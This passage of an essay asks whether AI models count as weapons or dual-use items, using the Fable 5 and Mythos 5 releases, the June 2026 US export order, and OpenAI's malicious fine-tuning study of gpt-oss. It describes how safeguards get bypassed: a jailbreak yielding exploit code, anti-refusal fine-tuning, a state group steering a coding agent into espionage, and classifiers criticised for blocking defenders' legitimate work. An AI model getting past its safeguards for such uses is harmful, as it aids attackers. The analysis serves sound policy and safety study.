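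Houkes and Vermaas also discuss aspirin, which is a painkiller under one plan and a blood thinner under another, although the tablets are the same. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the two are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. Hunting for exploitable flaws is an improper use of Fable 5 but one of the main reasons for giving defenders Mythos 5.

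Neither product is a designed weapon under any of these accounts, unless a user's intention counts as much as a maker's. Anthropic did not make them to injure people and does not tell customers to use them that way. The accounts differ mainly over harmful abilities that come with useful ones.

### Dual use, and the claim that nothing is intrinsically a weapon

In its broadest sense, the term "dual use" covers such abilities along with almost everything else. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, point out that kitchen knives account for at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. They suggest narrowing the term to technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, and think powerful language models qualify.

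The Australian philosopher John Forge tried to narrow the definition of dual use in another way. His provisional definition, in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (2010), covers knowledge, technologies and artefacts. An item is dual use if there is a sufficiently high risk that someone can use it to "design or produce a weapon", or a sufficiently great threat that someone can use it "in an improvised weapon". In both cases, weapons development must not be the item's "intended or primary purpose". By an improvised weapon he means one that somebody assembles from parts with other purposes, such as a bomb containing fertiliser, so his examples are mostly makeshift weapons rather than unaltered objects.

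Whether an item meets the definition depends on three contextual factors, all of which can change over time:

- Threat means that some group intends to carry out the bad use. Forge notes that the threat of car bombs in Northern Ireland had fallen over ten years, and he assumes that Iceland had none. Scissors become dual use when a traveller passes through airport security, and stop being so when the traveller leaves the baggage hall.
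- Risk is the likelihood that someone will use a piece of research to design weapons. Forge prefers this word for cases such as nuclear technology, because states that want nuclear weapons seldom threaten to use them.
- Values determine which uses count as bad. Forge treats all weapons innovation as bad, even when a friendly state does it for defence. He assumes this in the article and argues for it in other work. Someone who disagreed would classify some items differently.

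Parts of Forge's definition suit AI models well. Forge associates artefacts with improvised weapons and knowledge with purpose-built ones. A model is an artefact that supplies knowledge, so both halves of the definition can apply. It also makes sense that an unchanged model might become dual use because a capable criminal group took an interest in it.

Other parts of the definition suit AI less well. It depends on an item having a primary purpose, which a general-purpose model may not have. Forge also sees no point in applying the label to artefacts so widely available that nobody can control the supply. That would exempt many open-weight models once enough people had downloaded them, however dangerous they were.

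In a footnote, Forge assumes that people can tell purpose-built weapons from improvised ones. Bousquet, Grove and Shah, who wrote *Becoming weapon* (2017), would question this. "No human artefact is intrinsically a weapon", they write, not even a sword or an explosive, and a passenger aircraft or a trained dog can serve as one. In their view, a thing becomes a weapon through changes in its relations and context. They also deny that a weapon's design and uses follow straightforwardly from what people intend.

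Bousquet and colleagues' claim doesn't rule out designed weapons, the first class in the comparison with AI, because function is not intrinsic on the historical or use-plan accounts either. It depends on an object's ancestors, its place in a larger arrangement or a plan that people share. A sword can be a designed weapon because of why people kept making swords, even though nothing in the steel itself makes it one. Bousquet and colleagues themselves contrast the AK-47 rifle, whose design has barely changed in sixty years, with improvised explosive devices, which people piece together from repurposed objects and keep changing.

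I think they're right, though, that examining an object can provide evidence of its purpose but can't settle it alone. The same should hold for a model's weights.

### A reversed drug model and relabelled chatbots

Perhaps the clearest example of an AI system with a harmful objective is a specialised drug-discovery program. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, by Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022), describes an experiment at an American pharmaceutical company. The company's software proposed molecules that might make good medicines, and it normally penalised any that were likely to be toxic. For a conference on the misuse of science, the team made it reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including some known chemical warfare agents, though the team did not make any of the molecules.

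The software's objective was to find poisons, but the researchers' purpose was to warn their colleagues, so on the intention account they had not made a weapon. A malicious team could have run identical software and produced one. The reversed version is also an altered form of an ordinary tool, so it is at least as close to the makeshift weapons as to the designed ones.

Forge's definition fits the case more easily, because under it the original software was already dual use if there was a high enough risk that someone would use it to design a weapon. The harmful ability depended on a safety feature, since the software could avoid poisons only by predicting which molecules were poisonous. A general-purpose model may have similar knowledge, but it has no single objective of this kind for someone to reverse.

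Criminal chatbots look more like general-purpose models designed for harm. In 2023 a seller on hacking forums advertised WormGPT as a ChatGPT rival with no ethical limits, suitable for fraud and malicious code. It was reportedly based on GPT-J, an open model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks reported that two newer chatbots using the WormGPT name ran on mainstream models, one on xAI's Grok and the other on Mistral AI's Mixtral.

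The advertisements tell buyers to use the product for crime, which makes them use plans in Houkes and Vermaas's sense. That is a good reason to call the product a criminal tool, but it doesn't follow that the underlying model is one. A shopkeeper who relabelled ordinary hammers as weapons would change what he was selling them for without changing the hammers.

A chatbot and the model inside it can have different intended functions, which matters under the Supreme Court's reading of "weapon" as an instrument of combat. The difference also matters when tracing where a capability came from. The chatbots were designed for crime, but the sellers had built them by adapting Grok and Mixtral with instructions and possibly some further training, so most of what the chatbots could do must have come from the models' original developers.

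### Skills that the developer did not aim for

The hardest cases for the first class are hazardous skills that the developer of a mainstream model did not set out to create. Anthropic reports one in its launch announcement. It tested how well Mythos 5 could predict the effect of a genetic modification on the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which is part of designing viruses that carry gene therapies. The candidate modifications came from the company Dyno Therapeutics and were unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers.

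Anthropic "did not explicitly train" its models to predict viral shell assembly, but Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at this task. The company says shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and warns that the same capability could help someone design dangerous viruses.

The word "explicitly" matters because a model that has never practised a task may still have learned from a lot of text about the subject. But if nobody selected the model for its skill with viral shells, that skill was at most a system function in Preston's sense.

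Such surprises are not necessarily defects. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) argues that nothing intrinsic to artefacts limits them to the functions their makers intended, and that complex ones can be expected to behave in unplanned ways. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) cites the earlier example of GPT-4, which could navigate a map although OpenAI had not trained it to. Hickey argues that this breadth makes general models cheaper than narrow ones to convert from civilian to military use.

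In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave different accounts of how their models gained cyber skills. In February, OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex*. SecurityBrief Asia also reported this training. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, and that its skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

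If the developer's aim determined what a model is designed for, the same kind of skill would be part of the design in OpenAI's model and incidental in Anthropic's. Yet the skill led to tighter restrictions on Anthropic's model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview's ability a "step-change" over earlier models. Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into working components of an attack and combine them into complete attacks, which was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting access.

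OpenAI was less certain about GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had deliberately trained for cyber skills. The system card treats the model as having "High" cyber capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it reached that threshold. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was less guarded in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), where he called it the first model that "hits" the high rating. Whether a developer deliberately trained a model for a skill is evidently a poor guide to how dangerous that skill is.

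Critics could reply that Anthropic should not call such a skill unintended if it expected the skill, measured it and planned the release around it. Much of this criticism is fair, because anyone training a model to be much better at programming in 2026 had good reason to expect it to be better at hacking too. The UK government's AI Security Institute had tracked AI cyber capabilities since 2023, and its evaluation of Mythos Preview describes performance as already improving rapidly. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes tests of cybersecurity skills. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company refused to release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities.

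A developer can expect a skill to appear without aiming for it, just as a dentist expects to cause some pain but would rather cause none. One rough test of intent is whether the developer would have considered the training a failure if the skill had not appeared. By that test, a company that wanted a model good at coding need not have intended it to be good at hacking, although it may be hard to get one skill without the other. Testing a model for a skill is even weaker evidence of intent than expecting the skill, because a company may measure a hazard in order to control it. If testing for a skill were treated as proof of intent, developers would have a reason not to test.

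The reply is stronger as a claim about responsibility. In "Responsible Dual Use", a chapter in Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), Forge argues that scientists are responsible for what they foresee as well as what they intend. They can also be responsible for what they should have foreseen, so a developer does not avoid responsibility by declining to test.

Forge also suggests that researchers should justify a dual-use project as if the bad use were its main purpose, and then offer the good use as a reason not to abandon it. Only a good use that prevents harm would count. Repairing software before criminals can exploit it would presumably qualify, but writing software faster would not.

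The claim that a skill is unintended also gets weaker from one model to the next. Anthropic could plausibly describe Mythos Preview's hacking ability as a by-product. By June it was offering Mythos 5 to defenders as having "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". Anthropic was now giving customers a plan for using the model that relied on this skill, which is enough to make the skill a function on Houkes and Vermaas's account, whatever the training had aimed at. That function is defensive, so Mythos 5 is still not a designed weapon, but its cyber skill is now part of what Anthropic is selling.

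## Is a jailbroken model an ordinary object used unaltered?

Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, Fable 5 also has the hacking skill that Anthropic offers to defenders in Mythos 5, but behind safeguards. A jailbreak gets a user past those safeguards without changing the weights. The jailbroken model therefore seems comparable to an unaltered hammer, except that a person can swing a hammer without first defeating a safeguard.

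### The weights, the guard and the service

Whether a jailbreak alters the object depends on what counts as the object. If the object is the network's trained weights, a jailbreak leaves it unaltered, and the jailbroken model is an improvised weapon. But this reading has the awkward consequence that Anthropic could switch off every classifier outside the network without altering the object.

On the guard reading, a jailbreak matters because the user has defeated a safeguard the maker added to prevent this use. Drilling out a starter gun's blocked barrel also defeats a safeguard, but the barrel then stays open for anyone who picks up the gun, whereas a jailbreak works only for someone who supplies the right input. A closer comparison is a customer who lies to a pharmacist to obtain a restricted drug. The lie changes neither the drug nor the pharmacist, yet it would be odd to say the customer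 merely used an ordinary object. The three weapon classes have no place for this case because they sort objects by how people make, alter and use them, not by how someone gained access.

On the service reading, the object is everything the customer deals with. Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as separate AI systems that look for misuse and stop the main model from responding. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using one model's answers to train another), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. On this reading, Fable 5 is a bundle of at least two language models and several classifiers, so it is a different object from Mythos 5 even though they share weights. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with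 the cyber safeguards, which would be a third object.

A jailbreak changes no component of the service, but it briefly makes one product behave in some respects like another that the maker has decided not to sell to that customer. This seems the most accurate description for closed models, whose weights customers never handle. The events of June 2026 show how much can depend on how a government interprets a jailbreak.

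### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released both products on 9 June, but gave Mythos 5 only to members of its Project Glasswing programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

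On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer" of the Mythos or Fable models. The order, which Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes, covered every destination and every foreign person, including Anthropic employees and others living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

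The order restricted both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is puzzling if the bypass was the problem. Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5's users, so a way past Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. Restricting both products makes more sense if officials saw the underlying model as the dangerous object.

The way access returned fits the service reading better. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). The letter followed Anthropic's work to address the risks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, which had fewer technical safeguards than Fable 5, therefore returned first, to a list of named organisations. Fable 5 had to wait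 until the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and returned on 1 July with an additional classifier. In its account, Anthropic mentions no change to the underlying model.

### Exporting a model that stays on its server

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains.

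The letter relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters, for *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that Commerce had never used this power before.
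- The export regulations let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

The military intelligence rule depends on who holds the item and why, much like the Chemical Weapons Convention's test of the holder's intention. But Lutnick applied the rule to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

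It was also legally unclear whether anyone had exported anything. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies three things the government might have been trying to control. The first is the model's weights, which fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mostly affect the company's foreign staff. The second is dangerous outputs, which might count as "technology" if someone needs them to develop or use controlled items such as tools for cyberattacks. The third and broadest is any access to the running model, which is how Anthropic understood the order.

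Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts both of the wider theories. The letter named the two models and did not mention particular outputs. As for access, the regulations cover the "release" of technology to a foreign person, but a user who receives an answer never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can reconstruct a model's abilities by distillation. However, the regulations don't treat showing a foreign person a program's machine-readable code inside the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model an export when the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't have that effect for ordinary software.

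Past practice also counts against the order. The department issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The law's traditional object is close to the weights reading, but the order in effect regulated the service. Reddie describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

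The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters saw a copy on 15 June and Bloomberg published the text the next day. Bloomberg notes that the letter cited the legal powers but gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary. The letter also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the evening of the order, complains that the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

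Four members of the House, from both parties, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the technical evaluations and the criteria for lifting the order. In the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. That question matters for classification, because a capability found in many unrestricted products is a strange reason to single out one of them.

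In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. He said that other departments had not carried out a review and that none was required.

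### What the bypass produced

Anthropic repeated the Amazon work on other models. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos-class models.

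The company had an obvious interest in that result, but some outsiders support it. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the research at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the behaviour as routine defensive work and says no developer can remove it without making a model worse at repairing software. More than 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the controls.

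If Moussouris is right, the guard reading fits this incident badly. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that anything that gets past them is likely to be harmless too. It calls this band of probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made it unusually wide for Fable 5. A minor jailbreak gets only into the margin, a narrow harmful one obtains some specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one opens up a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic classes the reported bypasses of Fable 5 as minor, which means they defeated a guard but did not reach the dangerous behaviours it is there to block.

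The repair supports this interpretation. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported at launch that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests passed to it. But Opus 4.8 was among the models that could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so the repaired service may still give a user much the same help through Opus 4.8. The service also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, so the repair inconvenienced defenders and probably did little to hinder attackers.

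Defenders of the order give a different account. David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described export controls as a reluctant last resort, an account that Rozenshtein contrasts with the company's. An official also said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it. These accounts could all be true if officials changed their minds after seeing the Amazon report.

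The government's case could rest on the weakness of the safeguard, because even a test that produces something trivial can reveal a flaw that a persistent user might exploit to get something more serious. The UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief early test, though nobody had completed one by the end of June. Anthropic itself describes the model as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled humans.

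The fear of foreign intelligence services also had some basis. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how a state-sponsored group manipulated an earlier Anthropic coding agent into running an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Christakis (2026), allows that the June order may reflect a legitimate security concern, or else a misguided or disproportionate response.

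Some critics also overstated their case. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the experts argued in their open letter that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of its own product. In July, government testers in Britain and America found a wide gap between closed and open models. On 41 tasks involving recent flaws in a browser component, the most capable closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on about 20, while Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, achieved it on none. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the testers had disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the scores do not describe those models as customers ordinarily get them. They show that the closed models had capabilities worth guarding,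 but not that Anthropic was far ahead of its closed rivals.

On balance, the critics of this order have the better argument, even if the worry behind it was reasonable. Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be enough to justify recalling a product, because the same standard would halt nearly every new release in the industry. Reddie agrees that requiring a model nobody can jailbreak would set an unattainable standard. The officials who imposed the order never publicly explained what lesser standard they applied, and they left other models with overlapping abilities on the market. Senator Mark Warner's middle position seems sensible. He told CyberScoop that export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be warranted, but only under a transparent process with consistent rules.

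### Four criteria for scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic responded by proposing a common scale for jailbreak severity and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to reach a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | What the score depends on |
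|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output that significantly speeds up even experts, beyond what existing tools can do | The model's output and the alternatives available elsewhere |
| Breadth | One technique that works on many targets or kinds of attack | How much of the service's protection fails |
| Ease of weaponization | Little effort or skill needed to get from the technique to a working attack | The service and the user's skill with language models |
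| Discoverability | A technique that is public or very easy to find | What other people know and have published |

Breadth is the only criterion that mainly concerns the object, and it makes sense only if the object is the service rather than the weights. The weights are equally open or closed to every technique, but techniques differ in how much they get out of the protected system.

Ease of weaponization is the closest match to the legal idea of a readily convertible object, since both depend on effort and skill. The draft also separates two kinds of skill, a distinction that is unnecessary in firearms law. It places hacking expertise under capability gain, because a jailbreak that replaces an expert's judgment gives the attacker more, and expertise in handling language models under ease of weaponization. A technique could therefore help an expert hacker enormously and still require months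 of work from someone who knows how these models behave.

A technique's discoverability can change while the service and the attacker stay the same. It can score zero while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and it gets the full score once somebody posts it online.

Capability gain has the most influence, because a score of zero ends the assessment and makes the jailbreak informational. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same behaviour would score zero today, because the baseline has changed and every scanner now detects the flaw.

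Anthropic's classifiers already use a similar baseline. They are supposed to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, while allowing it to find many that those models can. What counts as bypassing the classifiers therefore changes as competing models improve.

By this measure the June bypass would probably score zero, since weaker models could do the same things. The result is convenient for the company that wrote the scale, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. The scale measures the extra harm from one jailbreak quite well, but it could miss a general rise in danger. If two companies release equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards, each can point to the other's model and report that a jailbreak of its own adds no capability. An open-weight release would lower the scores for all developers at once.

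None of the four criteria concerns what the user intends. A defender who gets past a classifier to repair a hospital's software scores the same as a thief who uses the same technique. This is reasonable for a scale meant to help engineers decide what to fix first, but the scale can't identify an improvised weapon in the legal sense, where the holder's intention is decisive.

The draft partly addresses the complaint of vagueness that Judge O'Connor upheld against the American gun-kit rule, because it sets severity levels by adding up scores. But assessors may raise the final level, though not lower it, if they think the scores are too low for the danger, for example when a jailbreak has no quick remedy. A company could still be unsure how severe its jailbreak was until assessors had decided whether to raise the level.

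There is no public sign that the industry had adopted the framework by early December 2026. Anthropic called the published version an early draft, but it opened a channel for researchers to report suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises the channel as more transparent than usual, because researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may report the same technique to other companies. It adds that most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes entirely.

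### Fable and Mythos after June

Anthropic kept the arrangement that the June order had interrupted. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again shared one underlying model. TechSpot reported that Fable 5.1 was broadly available and blocked some high-risk work in cybersecurity and scientific research, while Mythos 5.1 had fewer restrictions and went only to approved cybersecurity and life-sciences organisations. The 5.2 versions, released on 9 November, followed the same pattern. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

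Verifying users allows the assessment to consider who is using the model. Anthropic's guidance for Fable 5 described penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, as high-risk work that is legitimate or harmful depending on who does it and under what authorization. A classifier that sees only a conversation can't reliably establish either, so Anthropic blocked the whole category in Fable 5 until it had better ways to identify trustworthy users. Some defenders resented this, and after the models' return, Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

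The verification programmes check the customer in advance, much as a firearms dealer checks a buyer, and then supply the model with fewer safeguards. An approved customer does not need a jailbreak to misuse the abilities that Anthropic has unlocked in Mythos. Mythos would then be a fairly clear case of an improvised weapon, because the customer would not have altered it or defeated a safeguard.

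## Does fine-tuning add a dangerous capability or uncover one?

Anthropic's customers cannot change the weights of Fable or Mythos, but users of an open-weight model can, and they can pass on the altered copy. Fine-tuning therefore meets the alteration test much better than a jailbreak does. Whether the result resembles a bat with a nail through it depends on what the extra training did. It can have three effects:

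- It can remove refusals, so that the model gives answers it could already have given.
- It can bring out a skill that the model had but used unreliably or not at all.
- It can teach the model something new.

Only teaching a model a new skill closely resembles turning a tool into a weapon. Removing refusals is more like taking the guard off a circular saw, which makes the saw more dangerous but doesn't change the blade. Bringing out a skill the model already has is harder to classify. It is like oiling a seized saw, which then cuts far better but with the same teeth it had before.

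Whether fine-tuning adds a dangerous capability or uncovers one affects who is responsible for it. If fine-tuning only removed refusals, the capability came from the original developer, but if it taught the model something new, much of the capability came from whoever fine-tuned it. Separating the two effects requires testing at least the released model, a version that no longer refuses, and a version trained further in the dangerous subject. OpenAI tested all three in 2025.

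### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Developers of open-weight models usually report how often the released version refuses unsafe requests, which reveals little about a model that attackers can retrain.

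The researchers distinguished two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. Anti-refusal training makes the model comply with unsafe requests. Domain-specific capability training is meant to make the model better at the dangerous subject, though the researchers note that someone could do this innocently, for example to build a model for general science or defensive security work. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build an equally good model from scratch.

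After anti-refusal training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The team then trained it further in biology and improved its web browsing. The table shows this version's scores on the four main biology tests, alongside human scores from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
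|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% (approximate expert score) | Above the experts; the released model scored zero because it refused |
| Multiple-choice questions on obscure laboratory know-how | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median expert); 54% (a stricter expert benchmark) | Below both |
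| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

The main closed model used for comparison was a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusals. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on laboratory know-how and did worse on the other three tests. The open-weight models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all Chinese. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models, but often only slightly. It was about level with Kimi K2 on know-how, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on published protocols, and indistinguishable from all three on the long written answers. It was clearly ahead of them on unpublished protocols, but so was gpt-oss before the malicious fine-tuning.

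SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with a browser.

The released model scored zero on the written answers because it declined to answer, so the rise to above expert level doesn't show that it learned anything. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser. Removing refusals is like taking the guard off a saw. The browser is a tool outside the model, although the team also trained the model to use it.

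Some of the improvement came from greater ability in biology, but the study can't show whether the model had learned something new or had become more reliable at something it could already do. OpenAI says its training method "adds new capabilities", but the method was reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that a model already produces at least occasionally. Deliberate teaching also had limits. The team gave the model extra practice at finding errors in protocols because it was furthest behind the experts there, and it still didn't catch up.

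Fine-tuning made less difference to the cybersecurity results. The study tested models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a competitor exploits a vulnerable program to find hidden text, and on five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where an attacker must link several steps together. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the fine-tuned model was still 3 points below o3. No model completed any cyber range scenario without hints. The study implies that hints led to some successes, but the model card states that no model succeeded even with them.

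Malicious fine-tuning probably achieved so little here because the original model had never refused on the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser hardly helped either, since the fine-tuned model did not try to use it 74% of the time and found something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too early on a promising approach, and the model had already been trained extensively to work independently.

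Other methods of elicitation added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues extrapolate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A skill that appears once in hundreds of attempts is hard to call either present or absent. The researchers note that a well-funded attacker might accept those odds when searching published code for flaws, but not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

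### How much risk the release added

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned versions had not reached the company's "High" level in either field. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. Their results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

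The comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to other open models, because the researchers didn't maliciously fine-tune those models or give them the same tools. But the absolute scores may be too low, because the training material was limited, the software around the model was simple, and the researchers did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

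A small added risk can also be misleading, much as it can on Anthropic's jailbreak scale. The researchers themselves warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could reach dangerous levels without any one of them looking like a large step.

METR (2025), an independent evaluation group, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval to publish the review. OpenAI reported adopting 9 of the group's 17 recommendations. OpenAI told METR that it had registered thresholds for "High" biological capability internally in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning. Outsiders can therefore see most of the evidence but cannot tell how close the model came to the thresholds.

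METR also describes a case that the study excluded, in which a biology start-up might extensively retrain a model for its own purposes and publish the weights, and other people might then use that model as their starting point. This seems a more likely way for a model to gain new knowledge than the one OpenAI tested, since the company would have specialist data and a legitimate reason to use it. The start-up would have altered the model without making a weapon, and the person who later misused it might not need to alter it further.

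The study's main point of comparison is also out of date. SecureBio's 2026 *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this newer OpenAI model outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests. The best open models have advanced too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* puts the Chinese model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading American models, although the July tests on browser flaws found a much wider gap in hacking ability. OpenAI's finding that fine-tuning could not make a mid-2025 model highly dangerous is therefore weak evidence about an open model that is more capable before fine-tuning.

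### A model that never learned the material

Fine-tuning could uncover knowledge in gpt-oss because the model already had it. In *Deep Ignorance*, first circulated in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) built models that lacked much of that knowledge. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full collection of text, and removed documents related to dual-use biology before training the others. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents, including many harmless ones, because the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

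The researchers tested the models with questions about fairly harmless biology, as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on a fill-in-the-blank version of the test. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of threat-related biology text, over as many as 10,000 steps, each adjusting the weights once. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a hazardous subject comes up.

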